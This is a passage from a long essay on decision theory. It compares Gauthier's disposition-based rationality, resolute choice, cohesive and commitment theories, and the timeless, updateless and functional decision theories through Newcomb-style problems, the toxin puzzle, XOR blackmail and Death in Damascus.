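The cooperative disposition is better when r is above 0.75. If r is 0.9, it earns 1.8 on average against 1.2 for the defecting one, and if r is 0.6 the figures are the other way round. The required accuracy is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the stakes are different. A cooperative disposition raises your chance of being trusted by 2r − 1. Trust is worth 2 to you and cooperating costs you 1, whereas in Newcomb's problem the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. (Gauthier's own agents are more careful than these and defect against anyone they take for a defector. That complicates the sums, but the answer still depends on how well people read each other.)

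Suppose the other player has judged you to be a cooperator and has already cooperated. You would get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A straightforward maximiser would defect, but Gauthier thought you should cooperate, because the act comes from the disposition that had the highest expected payoff for you.

Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and defect anyway, which would earn 3 every time. Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to manage this reliably. He later gave up that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what one loses by keeping promises. Parfit reasonably asked what those benefits would be for someone whose insincere promises worked just as well.

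### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

Keeping an agreement at least does the other person some good, which may be why it seems rational. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), following through does nobody else any good. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A device will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink anything to keep it. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would penalise you for not drinking.

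Most people would gladly be ill for a day to get a million dollars. But you can foresee tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking. Kavka concluded that you would find it very hard to form the intention to drink, because we base our intentions on reasons to act and not on reasons to have the intention. Gauthier's view is that you can form it, because intending to drink and then drinking is better than any other plan you could honestly adopt. Drinking is therefore rational, and nothing stops you from intending it.

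Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted "sophisticated" choosers, who adopt only plans they predict they will later want to carry out, with "resolute" choosers, who adopt the best plan and carry it out because they adopted it. The sophisticated chooser never gets the million. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes McClennen's description of his book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

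Resolute choosers are still in rational control when they act on an earlier decision. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that a decision about the future does not trigger a mechanism that later takes over the agent's body. The past decision seems to have authority over the agent, but it is hard to explain where this authority comes from when the agent can see that the act will do it no good.

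Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys the attempts. She uses "resoluteness" to mean a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with your present preferences. One of her examples is a young person who wants a comfortable retirement. A single small saving makes no real difference to his retirement, so on each payday he would rather spend the money and leave the saving to his future selves. If he always does this, he retires poor, which none of those selves wanted. He could look for a savings scheme that penalises him for spending, but if resoluteness is rational, this is needlessly roundabout, because he can just decide to save and then do it.

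Some arguments in Andreou's survey concern the rationality of not reconsidering a decision. Leaving a settled question alone is often sensible, because reopening it takes effort and invites temptation. This reasoning supports the saver, but it gives much less support to someone deciding whether to drink the toxin, who has a whole morning to think and needs almost no effort to see that drinking it won't earn anything.

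Some philosophers distinguish evaluating actions directly from evaluating the procedures by which people deliberate. They conclude that if the best procedure sometimes lets you act against your preferences, it is rational to do so when the procedure calls for it. This is essentially Gauthier's step. Andreou suspects that the contrast between actions and procedures is too simple. She distinguishes evaluating something "on the whole" from evaluating it "through time", and suggests that actions and procedures get matching verdicts if we evaluate both in the same way. In the toxin puzzle, the best whole plan you can honestly make is to intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and drink it. In the afternoon, the best way to continue is to pour the toxin away, and the best procedure to have from then on is one that lets you do that. The verdicts match, but that doesn't settle which way of evaluating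 should guide you in the afternoon. Bermúdez (2010) thinks resolute choice fails here because it seems compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another.

### Bombs and coconuts

Parfit's first objection is that different dispositions can be good for us at different times. Suppose you and another person are alone on a desert island, and neither of you can deceive the other. The other person has a bomb and, hoping to enslave you, has become someone who always carries out threats. Your only defence is to become someone who always ignores threats, and you do. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Is it rational to refuse?

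Gauthier at first accepted that it was. He later revised his view so that a disposition no longer has authority once you learn that acquiring it was a mistake. Parfit then changed the example. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved your life, so that acquiring the disposition was good for you overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. You will soon be free if you give up the coconut. The revised view implies that you should die instead. Parfit suggests a third version on which only the present value of the disposition matters. The table shows what each version implies, with the toxin puzzle added for comparison:

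| Acting on a disposition is rational if you have reason to believe that... | Drink the toxin? | Refuse the coconut? | Refuse it if the disposition once saved your life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make your life go better (judged at the time) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| acquiring it did make your life go better | Yes | No | Yes |
| having it now is making your life go better | No | No | No |

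The third version keeps you alive, but it undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy is useful while you are negotiating an agreement. If you could later break the agreement quickly and in secret, you would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

A commenter on the online essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* suggests that a better disposition would be to ignore threats except those that plainly come from an accidental mental glitch. Parfit anticipates this kind of reply. Gauthier had said that any exception might make the disposition less valuable in advance, and Parfit adds that if we allow exceptions for threats, we must also allow them for promises. Whether an exception is harmful depends on whether other people can exploit it. In this case they can, because someone who can fake a glitch can use threats to get a lot of coconuts.

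### Theories that fix a time of evaluation

A theory can avoid Gauthier's shifting between versions by stating which moment counts. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, develops such a theory after rejecting a defense of the standard one by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes, first half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. Each piece is worth its size in utility, but Eve loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends at −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she could take the first hundred and stop. They conclude that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself, not in decision theory.

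Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, because she has more options. It is true that she would be all right in that situation, but this doesn't make the theory's advice any better in the one she is in. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding. Meacham constructs one that can, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do:

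CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

Here S is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, w ranges over possible worlds, and u gives the agent's initial utilities. The term ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S, and we can read the supposition either causally or evidentially. The agent finds the best strategy and does what that strategy prescribes for the present problem. It uses what it has learned to identify which problem it is in, but not to rank the strategies.

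An example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius shows the difference this makes. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent told that it will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one told that it will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by the agent's beliefs before it hears from the predictor, so an agent following that theory bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

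Cohesive agents don't need to have made a plan or have any willpower, which distinguishes the theory from Gauthier's and McClennen's. Several people asked Meacham why agents should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences and not by their current ones. He answers that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, and that we should judge the theory by its verdicts. He admits that some of these are unattractive. For example, suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. Another problem is deciding which beliefs count as initial.

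Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's version of the view. It judges a disposition from a "critical point" in the agent's past, and the agent now does what the best disposition at that point would have it do. In short episodes such as Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the first event in the story, so the agent one-boxes. If the predictor had examined the agent before the critical point, a disposition adopted at that point would come too late to influence the prediction, and we would have to move the point further back. Fisher accepts that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer his theory to CDT, but he argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

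Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, ties the moment to a physical object. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory uses the same kind of causal graph as CDT, but the agent calculates what would happen if it set its policy instead of its act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "a in this problem")) × U(o)

Here "do" marks what the agent sets in the graph. The policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program this is the original source code, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. The initial state of the universe doesn't count, even if it determined everything that followed, because it didn't implement anyone's decision procedure.

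The history of a problem therefore matters. Suppose two students each copy an algorithm from a professor's whiteboard into a machine, and the machines play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The writing on the whiteboard is both machines' policy, so each machine should reason as if it were choosing for both. If the professor had only written "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" and the students happened to choose the same one, the machines would have separate policies, and neither could treat the other's act as an effect of its own, even if they ran the same program as in the first case.

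Barnett also gives a good counterexample to the tempting principle that if it would have been rational to commit to something, it is rational to behave as if you had. Suppose a year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. You can't remember whether you preregistered, and you think the probability that you did is p. Preregistering and then joining would have been the best plan, with a gain of $50. But the expected gain from joining now is p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50, so you should join only if p is at least 0.5. Barnett's theory gives the same result, because the policies it compares differ only in what you do about joining now. The reason for this restriction is that the discount depends on whether you filled in a form last year, whereas the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on how you would choose.

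### Whether rationality passes from disposition to act

Even once the moment is fixed, these theories depend on the claim that an act is rational if it comes from a good disposition or policy, and Parfit rejects that claim. In an example he bases on Thomas Schelling's work, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is clearly rational. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, these acts are rational because they come from an advantageous disposition.

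Gauthier answered that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore stipulates that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts only do harm. Barnett, discussing an earlier version of the case, treats everything the man does under the drug as part of the best course of action, and so as rational. This is plausible for letting the robber escape without noting his number plate, since that matters to the robber, but not for burning the manuscripts. A better view is that the best policy is to take the drug and then do as little damage as possible, which excludes burning the manuscripts. The example is therefore a serious problem for Gauthier, who approves of whatever a good disposition produces, but a less serious one for theories that judge policies.

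Parfit's more general argument comes from a dispute between Gauthier and David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Both accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate. Lewis denied that retaliating would then be rational, and Gauthier replied that we cannot accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are an unwelcome side-effect. He thinks we can want a situation in which the acts will happen and still think the acts irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same objection to both Gauthier and Yudkowsky.

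A commenter there replies that an agent can't have the disposition without performing the act. To take both boxes, an agent would have to execute some instruction in its source code, and the predictor would have read that instruction. This is true if the predictor is perfect, and it gives the agent good reason not to expect $1,001,000. But Parfit doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks a valuable disposition may leave the agent unable to avoid an irrational act.

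Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we believed his theory. Parfit replied that a belief can be false even if holding it benefits us. Gauthier had already accepted this for beliefs about rationality, so it is hard to see how his argument could succeed.

Greene has a more promising defence, which doesn't start from the usefulness of a belief. He argues that decision theorists, like scientists testing a treatment, should remove the effects of false beliefs, limited ability and luck, vary one thing, and see who does best. Two-boxing wins if they vary the act, and one-boxing wins if they vary the decision theory, as with Easwaran's points of intervention. Greene favours varying the theory because it would be odd if rationality were still a hindrance once all the others had gone. Parfit doesn't find this odd. Even Gauthier accepted that reasoning well about what to believe could be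 a curse if someone rewarded bad reasoning, and Parfit thinks the same is true of acts. Greene has identified the disagreement precisely, but his experiments can't settle it because their results depend on which variable we choose to vary.

### Schmied's commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes that we stop arguing about the step. (LessWrong is an online forum where people developed much of FDT and UDT.) Suppose a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for the predictor, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing, if you can. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and thinks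 that making it is good by definition.

Someone who has made this commitment acts much as FDT or UDT recommends but doesn't have to call the acts rational. After the rescue in Parfit's hitchhiker, they can think at the cash machine that paying makes no sense, and pay anyway out of a kind of loyalty to their past self. In Schmied's terms, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Parfit could accept nearly all of this. Schmied claims that one general commitment, unlike a collection of good dispositions, also covers situations nobody anticipated, because you can work out what it requires when you get there. One of Fisher's defenders replied that a critical point at the beginning of time would achieve the same thing.

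The commitment is less obviously good than Schmied suggests. Last year it would have been good to commit to preregistering at the gym and joining, but it doesn't follow that you should join now. Schmied leaves what the commitment covers to further research. When a reader worried about locking in something crazy, Schmied answered that you could later decide you had never meant anything like that. That reassures the person making the commitment, but not a driver in the desert who wants to know whether they will pay. Another reader would give up a few hundred dollars to honour what a past self would have wanted, but wouldn't die for it. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes the commitment becomes "son-of-CDT", not an FDT agent.

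Schmied doesn't hold the theory himself but offers it as an easier way in for people who find FDT absurd. A commenter he addresses as "Wei", evidently Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too soon. Dai saw what is rational as a central part of the question of what we should do, and he cared more about getting that right than about making the recommendations easy to accept. He saw no sense in conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that people might accept that rationality has two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. A further comment, apparently also Dai's, warned that this could win more converts in the short run but leave everyone more confused in the long run.

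## The view that an agent chooses what its algorithm outputs

Wei Dai wanted an account of rationality that never requires an agent to force its future self to be irrational. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are attempts to give one. Both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Both also count these acts as rational when the agent performs them, so the agent doesn't need a pill or an earlier commitment to make it perform them.

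### A fixed algorithm with an undecided output

FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, though it is easy to mistake it for advice about which algorithm to have. Soares and Levinstein (2017) make this point in a footnote in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and say the same of causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2026, when he corrected Easwaran by saying that the algorithm is fixed and the agent determines only its output.

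The rules of addition fix the answer a calculator will give for 6288 + 1048, but you may not know that answer until you have done the sum. An FDT agent thinks of its own deliberation in a similar way. It is computing a function whose result it doesn't yet know, and the result will be whatever its reasoning arrives at. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has already modelled the same function and got the same result, with 99% reliability. So the agent asks which result would be best, given that the predictor will almost certainly have got it too. "One-box" is better, so the function returns it.

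Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, whose agent does compare algorithms. The agent runs an algorithm d. When it faces a choice, it works out how well it would do if it replaced d with each of a list of other algorithms, and copies the best. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied d. If the agent imagines replacing only the algorithm in its own head, the forecast stays the same and a two-boxing replacement looks $1,000 better. To get FDT's answer, it would have to imagine that everyone who modelled d had found d behaving like the replacement. That amounts to supposing that d itself had a different output, which is what FDT already does.

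FDT therefore counts some side-effects of an algorithm and ignores others. A forecast of the agent's choice varies with the output, so it counts. But suppose a mind-reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. An FDT agent is still an FDT agent whatever its algorithm outputs, so the prize makes no difference to which box it should take. (It might well buy a pill that turned it into an EDT agent before the mind-reader arrived, but buying a pill is an ordinary act with ordinary effects.)

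### Timeless and updateless decision theory

When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he favoured taking both boxes but asked one-boxers how the problem differs from cases like that of the career gene, where the dominance argument seems plainly right. Yudkowsky quotes this question at length and tries to answer it with timeless decision theory (TDT). TDT takes an ordinary causal diagram and adds nodes for the results of computations that the agent hasn't finished, including the agent's decision. The predictor's forecast depends on the decision node because the predictor made it by modelling the same computation, whereas the career gene doesn't depend on that node.

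Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum in the smoking lesion problem, because smoking really does cause cancer and this can confuse people. In his version, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die this way. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but chewers die more often overall because so many of them have the gene. A TDT agent chews gum, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also cooperates in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with someone who reasons as it does. Douglas Hofstadter had called this kind of cooperation "superrationality".

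Yudkowsky published TDT in 2010, but people had been discussing it online before then. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) saw little hope that TDT would be published soon and combined the forum's ideas with some of his own to form an alternative. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he posted his theory on 13 August 2009, before it was called UDT.

Dai's agent is a program with source code S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on this input. Any program that calls S with input X would get Y, and so would any program that calls different code that always gives the same output as S. A predictor's model of the agent can be code of this kind. Dai treats the physical world as a program too, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program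 the world is, so it has a list of candidates and preferences about how each of them should run.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out as a formula. The value of returning Y on input X is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a combined history, with one complete run of every program on the list, and U(E) is how good that history would be. M, which Dai called the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of E supposing that the algorithm returns Y when it receives X. The agent returns the Y with the highest total.

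The agent can behave as if it had learned from evidence, even though nothing in the formula updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. What it says after two red draws affects the score only in orderings of the balls that begin with two reds. In those orderings, the next ball is red three times in eight, so the average score is highest when the agent says 3/8. An agent that had updated would also say 3/8, but Dai's agent does so without ruling out the other orderings.

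When a predictor is involved, what the algorithm would output on one input can affect a history in which it never receives that input. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent pays after losing a coin toss because a predictor would have rewarded it if it had won, but only if it was the kind of agent that pays when it loses.

In February 2010 Dai posted an improvement called UDT1.1. Suppose two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, each have to say "A" or "B", and both win $10 if they say different things. Each copy knows its own label. The original rule chooses the output for label 1 separately from the output for label 2, and since each depends on the other, both copies could easily say "A". UDT1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

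EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, and M(f, E) is the probability of the combined history E if the algorithm implements f. The agent finds the best f without looking at its input, then returns what f prescribes for that input. Both copies do the same calculation, so they choose the same policy, such as "A if 1, B if 2". LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory this way and uses the agent's prior beliefs to judge which policy is best. TDT instead chooses an act for each state of knowledge.

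Yudkowsky and Soares gave FDT its fullest statement in 2017. In a paper published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, Soares and Levinstein call it a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies, but for simplicity they mostly write about one that chooses an act for the observation the agent has made.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent's act and the forecast "subjunctive dependence". Two events are related in this way if both depend on what the same function outputs, whether or not one causes the other. If two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Neither affects the other, and they would still agree if one had been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is mere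 correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. Someone who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. FDT agents therefore consider everything that CDT agents consider, as well as predictions and copies. An agent's present choice can also be linked to its own later ones. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a person would love to be fit but dislikes every trip to the gym. A CDT agent always skips the gym, because going today won't cause it to go next week. An FDT agent goes, because it sees that next week's decision will come from the same function applied to almost the same input.

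We can now put the three theories side by side. Each tells the agent to choose the act a with the highest total:

- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, Act = a) × U(o)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(Act = a)) × U(o)
- FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

In all three, o runs over the outcomes, U is utility, P is the agent's probabilities and x is what the agent has observed. As in Barnett's formula, "do" marks what the agent sets in its graph. G is that graph, which for FDT has to show what depends on the outputs of functions as well as what causes what. FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the graph that stands for what the FDT algorithm returns given these probabilities, this graph and this observation.

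The node refers to the calculation that the agent is doing. This is not circular, because the agent needs only a name for the result, not its value, just as you can write "let s be the sum" before adding anything up.

FDT's formula differs from CDT's in two ways. The agent sets its algorithm's output instead of its act, and it does not condition on its observation x. The observation still determines which node the agent sets, because the algorithm's output on seeing a full box and its output on seeing an empty box are separate nodes.

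### Newcomb's problem and the lesion

In Newcomb's problem, the agent makes no relevant observation. If it sets its output to "one-box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor filled the box, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it sets its output to "two-box", the chance of a full box is 1% and the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, while under CDT two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

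Once an FDT agent has worked this out, it is 99% sure that the large box is full, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares it still won't want to take both boxes. When it imagines taking both, it imagines its algorithm returning "two-box", in which case the predictor would probably have left the large box empty. They answer the dominance argument in the same way. Which act dominates depends on what you hold fixed, and two-boxing no longer dominates if you hold fixed the link between forecast and choice. They are right that dominance can't be a neutral test between the theories. But causalists have a reason to hold the contents of the box fixed, since nothing the agent does now will change them. FDT's defenders accept this but deny that it should guide the choice.

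The smoking lesion shows that FDT is not EDT under another name. Yudkowsky and Soares have to fill in how the lesion makes people love smoking, and they suppose that it changes the agent's utilities. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and −$1 to someone without it. People in the two groups therefore give their algorithms different inputs, and the lesion determines which of two outputs controls the act. The agent can't tell which group it is in. Suppose that it in fact has the lesion but thinks there is only a 50% chance of this, and that someone without the lesion would refrain. It then sets the output of the algorithm it is running:

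- Smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500
- Refrain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The $10,000 and $990,000 are the values of a 1% and a 99% chance of avoiding cancer. The chance of having the lesion is 50% in both lines because the algorithm's output doesn't affect whether the agent has it. An FDT agent therefore smokes, like a CDT agent and unlike an EDT agent.

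Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with EDT's defenders that it is odd for agents not to know what they want, and that the problem gives an EDT agent false beliefs. They have a better case against EDT, called XOR blackmail. There is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either you have no termites and would pay, or you have termites and would not pay. You receive the letter, which explains all this.

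If you pay, you have no termites. If you refuse, you do. An EDT agent therefore pays, and the tickle defence can't help, because the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. But paying does nothing about termites. If 1% of houses have them, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

People who pay get letters when their houses are fine, and people who refuse get letters when their houses are infested. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A CDT agent holds fixed that the letter has arrived. An FDT agent thinks a different output would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

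### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the agent has already seen that things turned out well. CDT and EDT agents condition on their safe arrival in the city, so they keep the money. An FDT agent uses the observation "I am in the city" only to identify the node to set, which is its algorithm's output given that observation. The driver's judgement depended on that output too, so the agent compares the same expected losses as it would have in the desert, $10,990 for paying and $990,000 for keeping the money, and it pays. The comparison still includes the chance of dying in the desert, although the agent can see that it did not die. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the equivalent reasoning in transparent Newcomb. The agent thinks of its current train of thought as the procedure it runs on seeing a full box. The predictor has already modelled that procedure, and the agent's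 body may or may not be carrying it out. If the procedure returned "two-box", the agent would most likely be looking at an empty box, and its body would be following the algorithm's output for an empty box instead.

This is the strangest part of the theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares know. They argue that such agents end up richer, and they also give an argument about the value of information. Learning something for free should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. But an EDT agent expects $990,000 from Newcomb's original problem and only $11,000 from the transparent version, so it would pay a great deal for a blindfold. An FDT agent expects $990,000 from the original and $990,010 from the transparent version. It gains $10 by looking because it can take the small box if the predictor has mistakenly left the large one empty. The argument counts against EDT, but it has less force against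 CDT here, because a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not it can see into them.

### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein think that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they look for clearer cases. In one, you are in Damascus when Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already decided where to wait, based on a perfect prediction of where you will be. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. The more confident you are that you will stay, the more CDT favours fleeing, and vice versa. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the dollar.

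A second version comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide where you go gives you a 50% chance of surviving, while without it you will certainly die. If your life is worth $1,000, the coin is worth $499 after its price. An FDT agent compares this with the $0 it expects without the coin, so it buys the coin. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so whatever it believes about where he is, at least one city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better. Going there without the coin seems worth at least $500, so the agent turns the coin down and dies.

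This is a bad result for CDT, at least in the versions that Soares and Levinstein discuss. They allow that some other version might buy the coin, and EDT buys it too, so the case doesn't favour FDT in particular. They also describe a case meant to defeat every standard version of CDT, in which you can climb Mount Olympus instead of going to either city. Climbing pays $500 if Death is waiting at the top, but wherever he is waiting, it pays less than going to either city. Convinced two-boxers probably won't be moved by this case because, as in Newcomb's problem, the option that leaves people better off pays less than the alternatives whatever the predictor has done.

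### Decisions and the rules behind them

FDT makes two changes to CDT at once, and it is useful to know which one makes the difference in a given case. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates them with a more detailed kind of causal graph. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a second node, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to the others. Let D be the agent's decision, P the prediction and U the payoff. The mechanism of D is the agent's decision rule, D̃, and the mechanism of P is the predictor's way of forecasting, P̃.

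In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to D, because the rule produces the decision. Another runs from D̃ to P̃ and on to P, because the predictor's forecasts depend on the rule. D and P both have arrows to U. The theories do different things with this one graph:

- A CDT agent sets D. This cuts the arrow from D̃, so the prediction stays as it was.
- An EDT agent conditions on D. The decision is evidence about D̃, which is evidence about P.
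- An FDT agent sets D̃. The effects reach U through the decision and through the prediction.

A decision rule in these graphs is only a policy. Setting it fixes what the algorithm returns for each observation, but not which program computes those outputs. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's statement that FDT does not choose between algorithms.

The diagram for transparent Newcomb needs one more arrow, from P to D, because the agent sees the prediction before it decides. An EDT agent conditions on P as well as D. Once P is known, the decision provides no further evidence about it, so the agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent sets D̃ without conditioning on P, so its choice can still affect the outcome through the prediction. It must both set D̃ and avoid conditioning on P. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a whole policy achieves nothing if the agent still conditions on what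 it has seen.

They call theories "updateful" if they condition on observations and "updateless" if they don't. This is independent of whether a theory treats the choice as evidence or as an intervention, so there is an updateless CDT and an updateless EDT. Interventions also come in two kinds, as the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin shows. You and your twin run the same source code in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Physically changing the policy in your machine would leave your twin's alone. Changing what the shared source code amounts to, wherever it runs, would change both. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of intervention logical, and it is the kind that FDT uses. With three ways of making the supposition and two ways of treating observations,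 they get six theories:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, the answer depends entirely on whether the theory is updateless. A causalist who stopped conditioning on observations and chose a policy would leave the $1,000, even if they believed only in physical dependence. Logical dependence matters against the twin, because neither machine's policy can causally affect the other's. So someone could accept FDT's answer to either problem and reject its answer to the other.

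UDT's place in the scheme is a little unclear. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended it to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because the two theories seem to be based on the same kind of dependence and neither has a full formal definition.

### Whether FDT evaluates acts

Easwaran compared the conflict between CDT and FDT to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, with FDT on the side of rules. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* puts FDT on the side of acts. The essay is about the question "What if everyone did that?" Molly wants Stephen to become president but knows that her vote almost certainly won't decide the election. Rule consequentialists can tell her to vote because they evaluate rules instead of acts, but they then have to say what share of people we should imagine accepting the rules. Brad Hooker uses 90% and has admitted that he worries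 about how to justify that figure.

The essay proposes to go on evaluating acts and to change the decision theory instead. The expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ P(MyAlg(input) = a □→ s) × U(a, s)

Here s ranges over states of the world, and the symbol □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be". The probability is therefore the probability that s would hold if Molly's algorithm returned a on its present input. If it did, other supporters who reason as she does would reach the same conclusion, so her decision can matter even though her vote alone does not. In the essay, the moral theorist decides how similar their reasoning has to be. EDT can't reliably replace FDT here. If Molly is already certain that the others will vote, her own vote is no evidence about what they will do, so EDT recommends staying at home.

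This formula assigns an expected utility to the act. But a footnote mentions a more complicated version of FDT, in which the agent finds the function from inputs to acts with the highest expected utility and then performs the act that function recommends. This is the policy version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, and it has the same form as UDT1.1. It assigns an expected utility to a policy and recommends an act only because the act belongs to the best policy, which is how rule consequentialists treat acts and rules. FDT always recommends an act, as Soares and Levinstein say, but the policy version doesn't evaluate acts directly.

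### What would follow if a function had a different output

FDT depends on being able to say what would be true if the agent's algorithm returned something else. But logic determines what a deterministic algorithm returns on a given input. If it returns "one-box", then it is impossible for it to return "two-box", just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Philosophers call conditionals that start from an impossibility counterpossibles, or, when the impossibility is logical, counterlogicals. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so "if my algorithm returned 'two-box', the large box would be empty" is true, but so is "if my algorithm returned 'two-box', the large box would contain a billion dollars". An agent needs some way to tell which of these conditionals are sensible.

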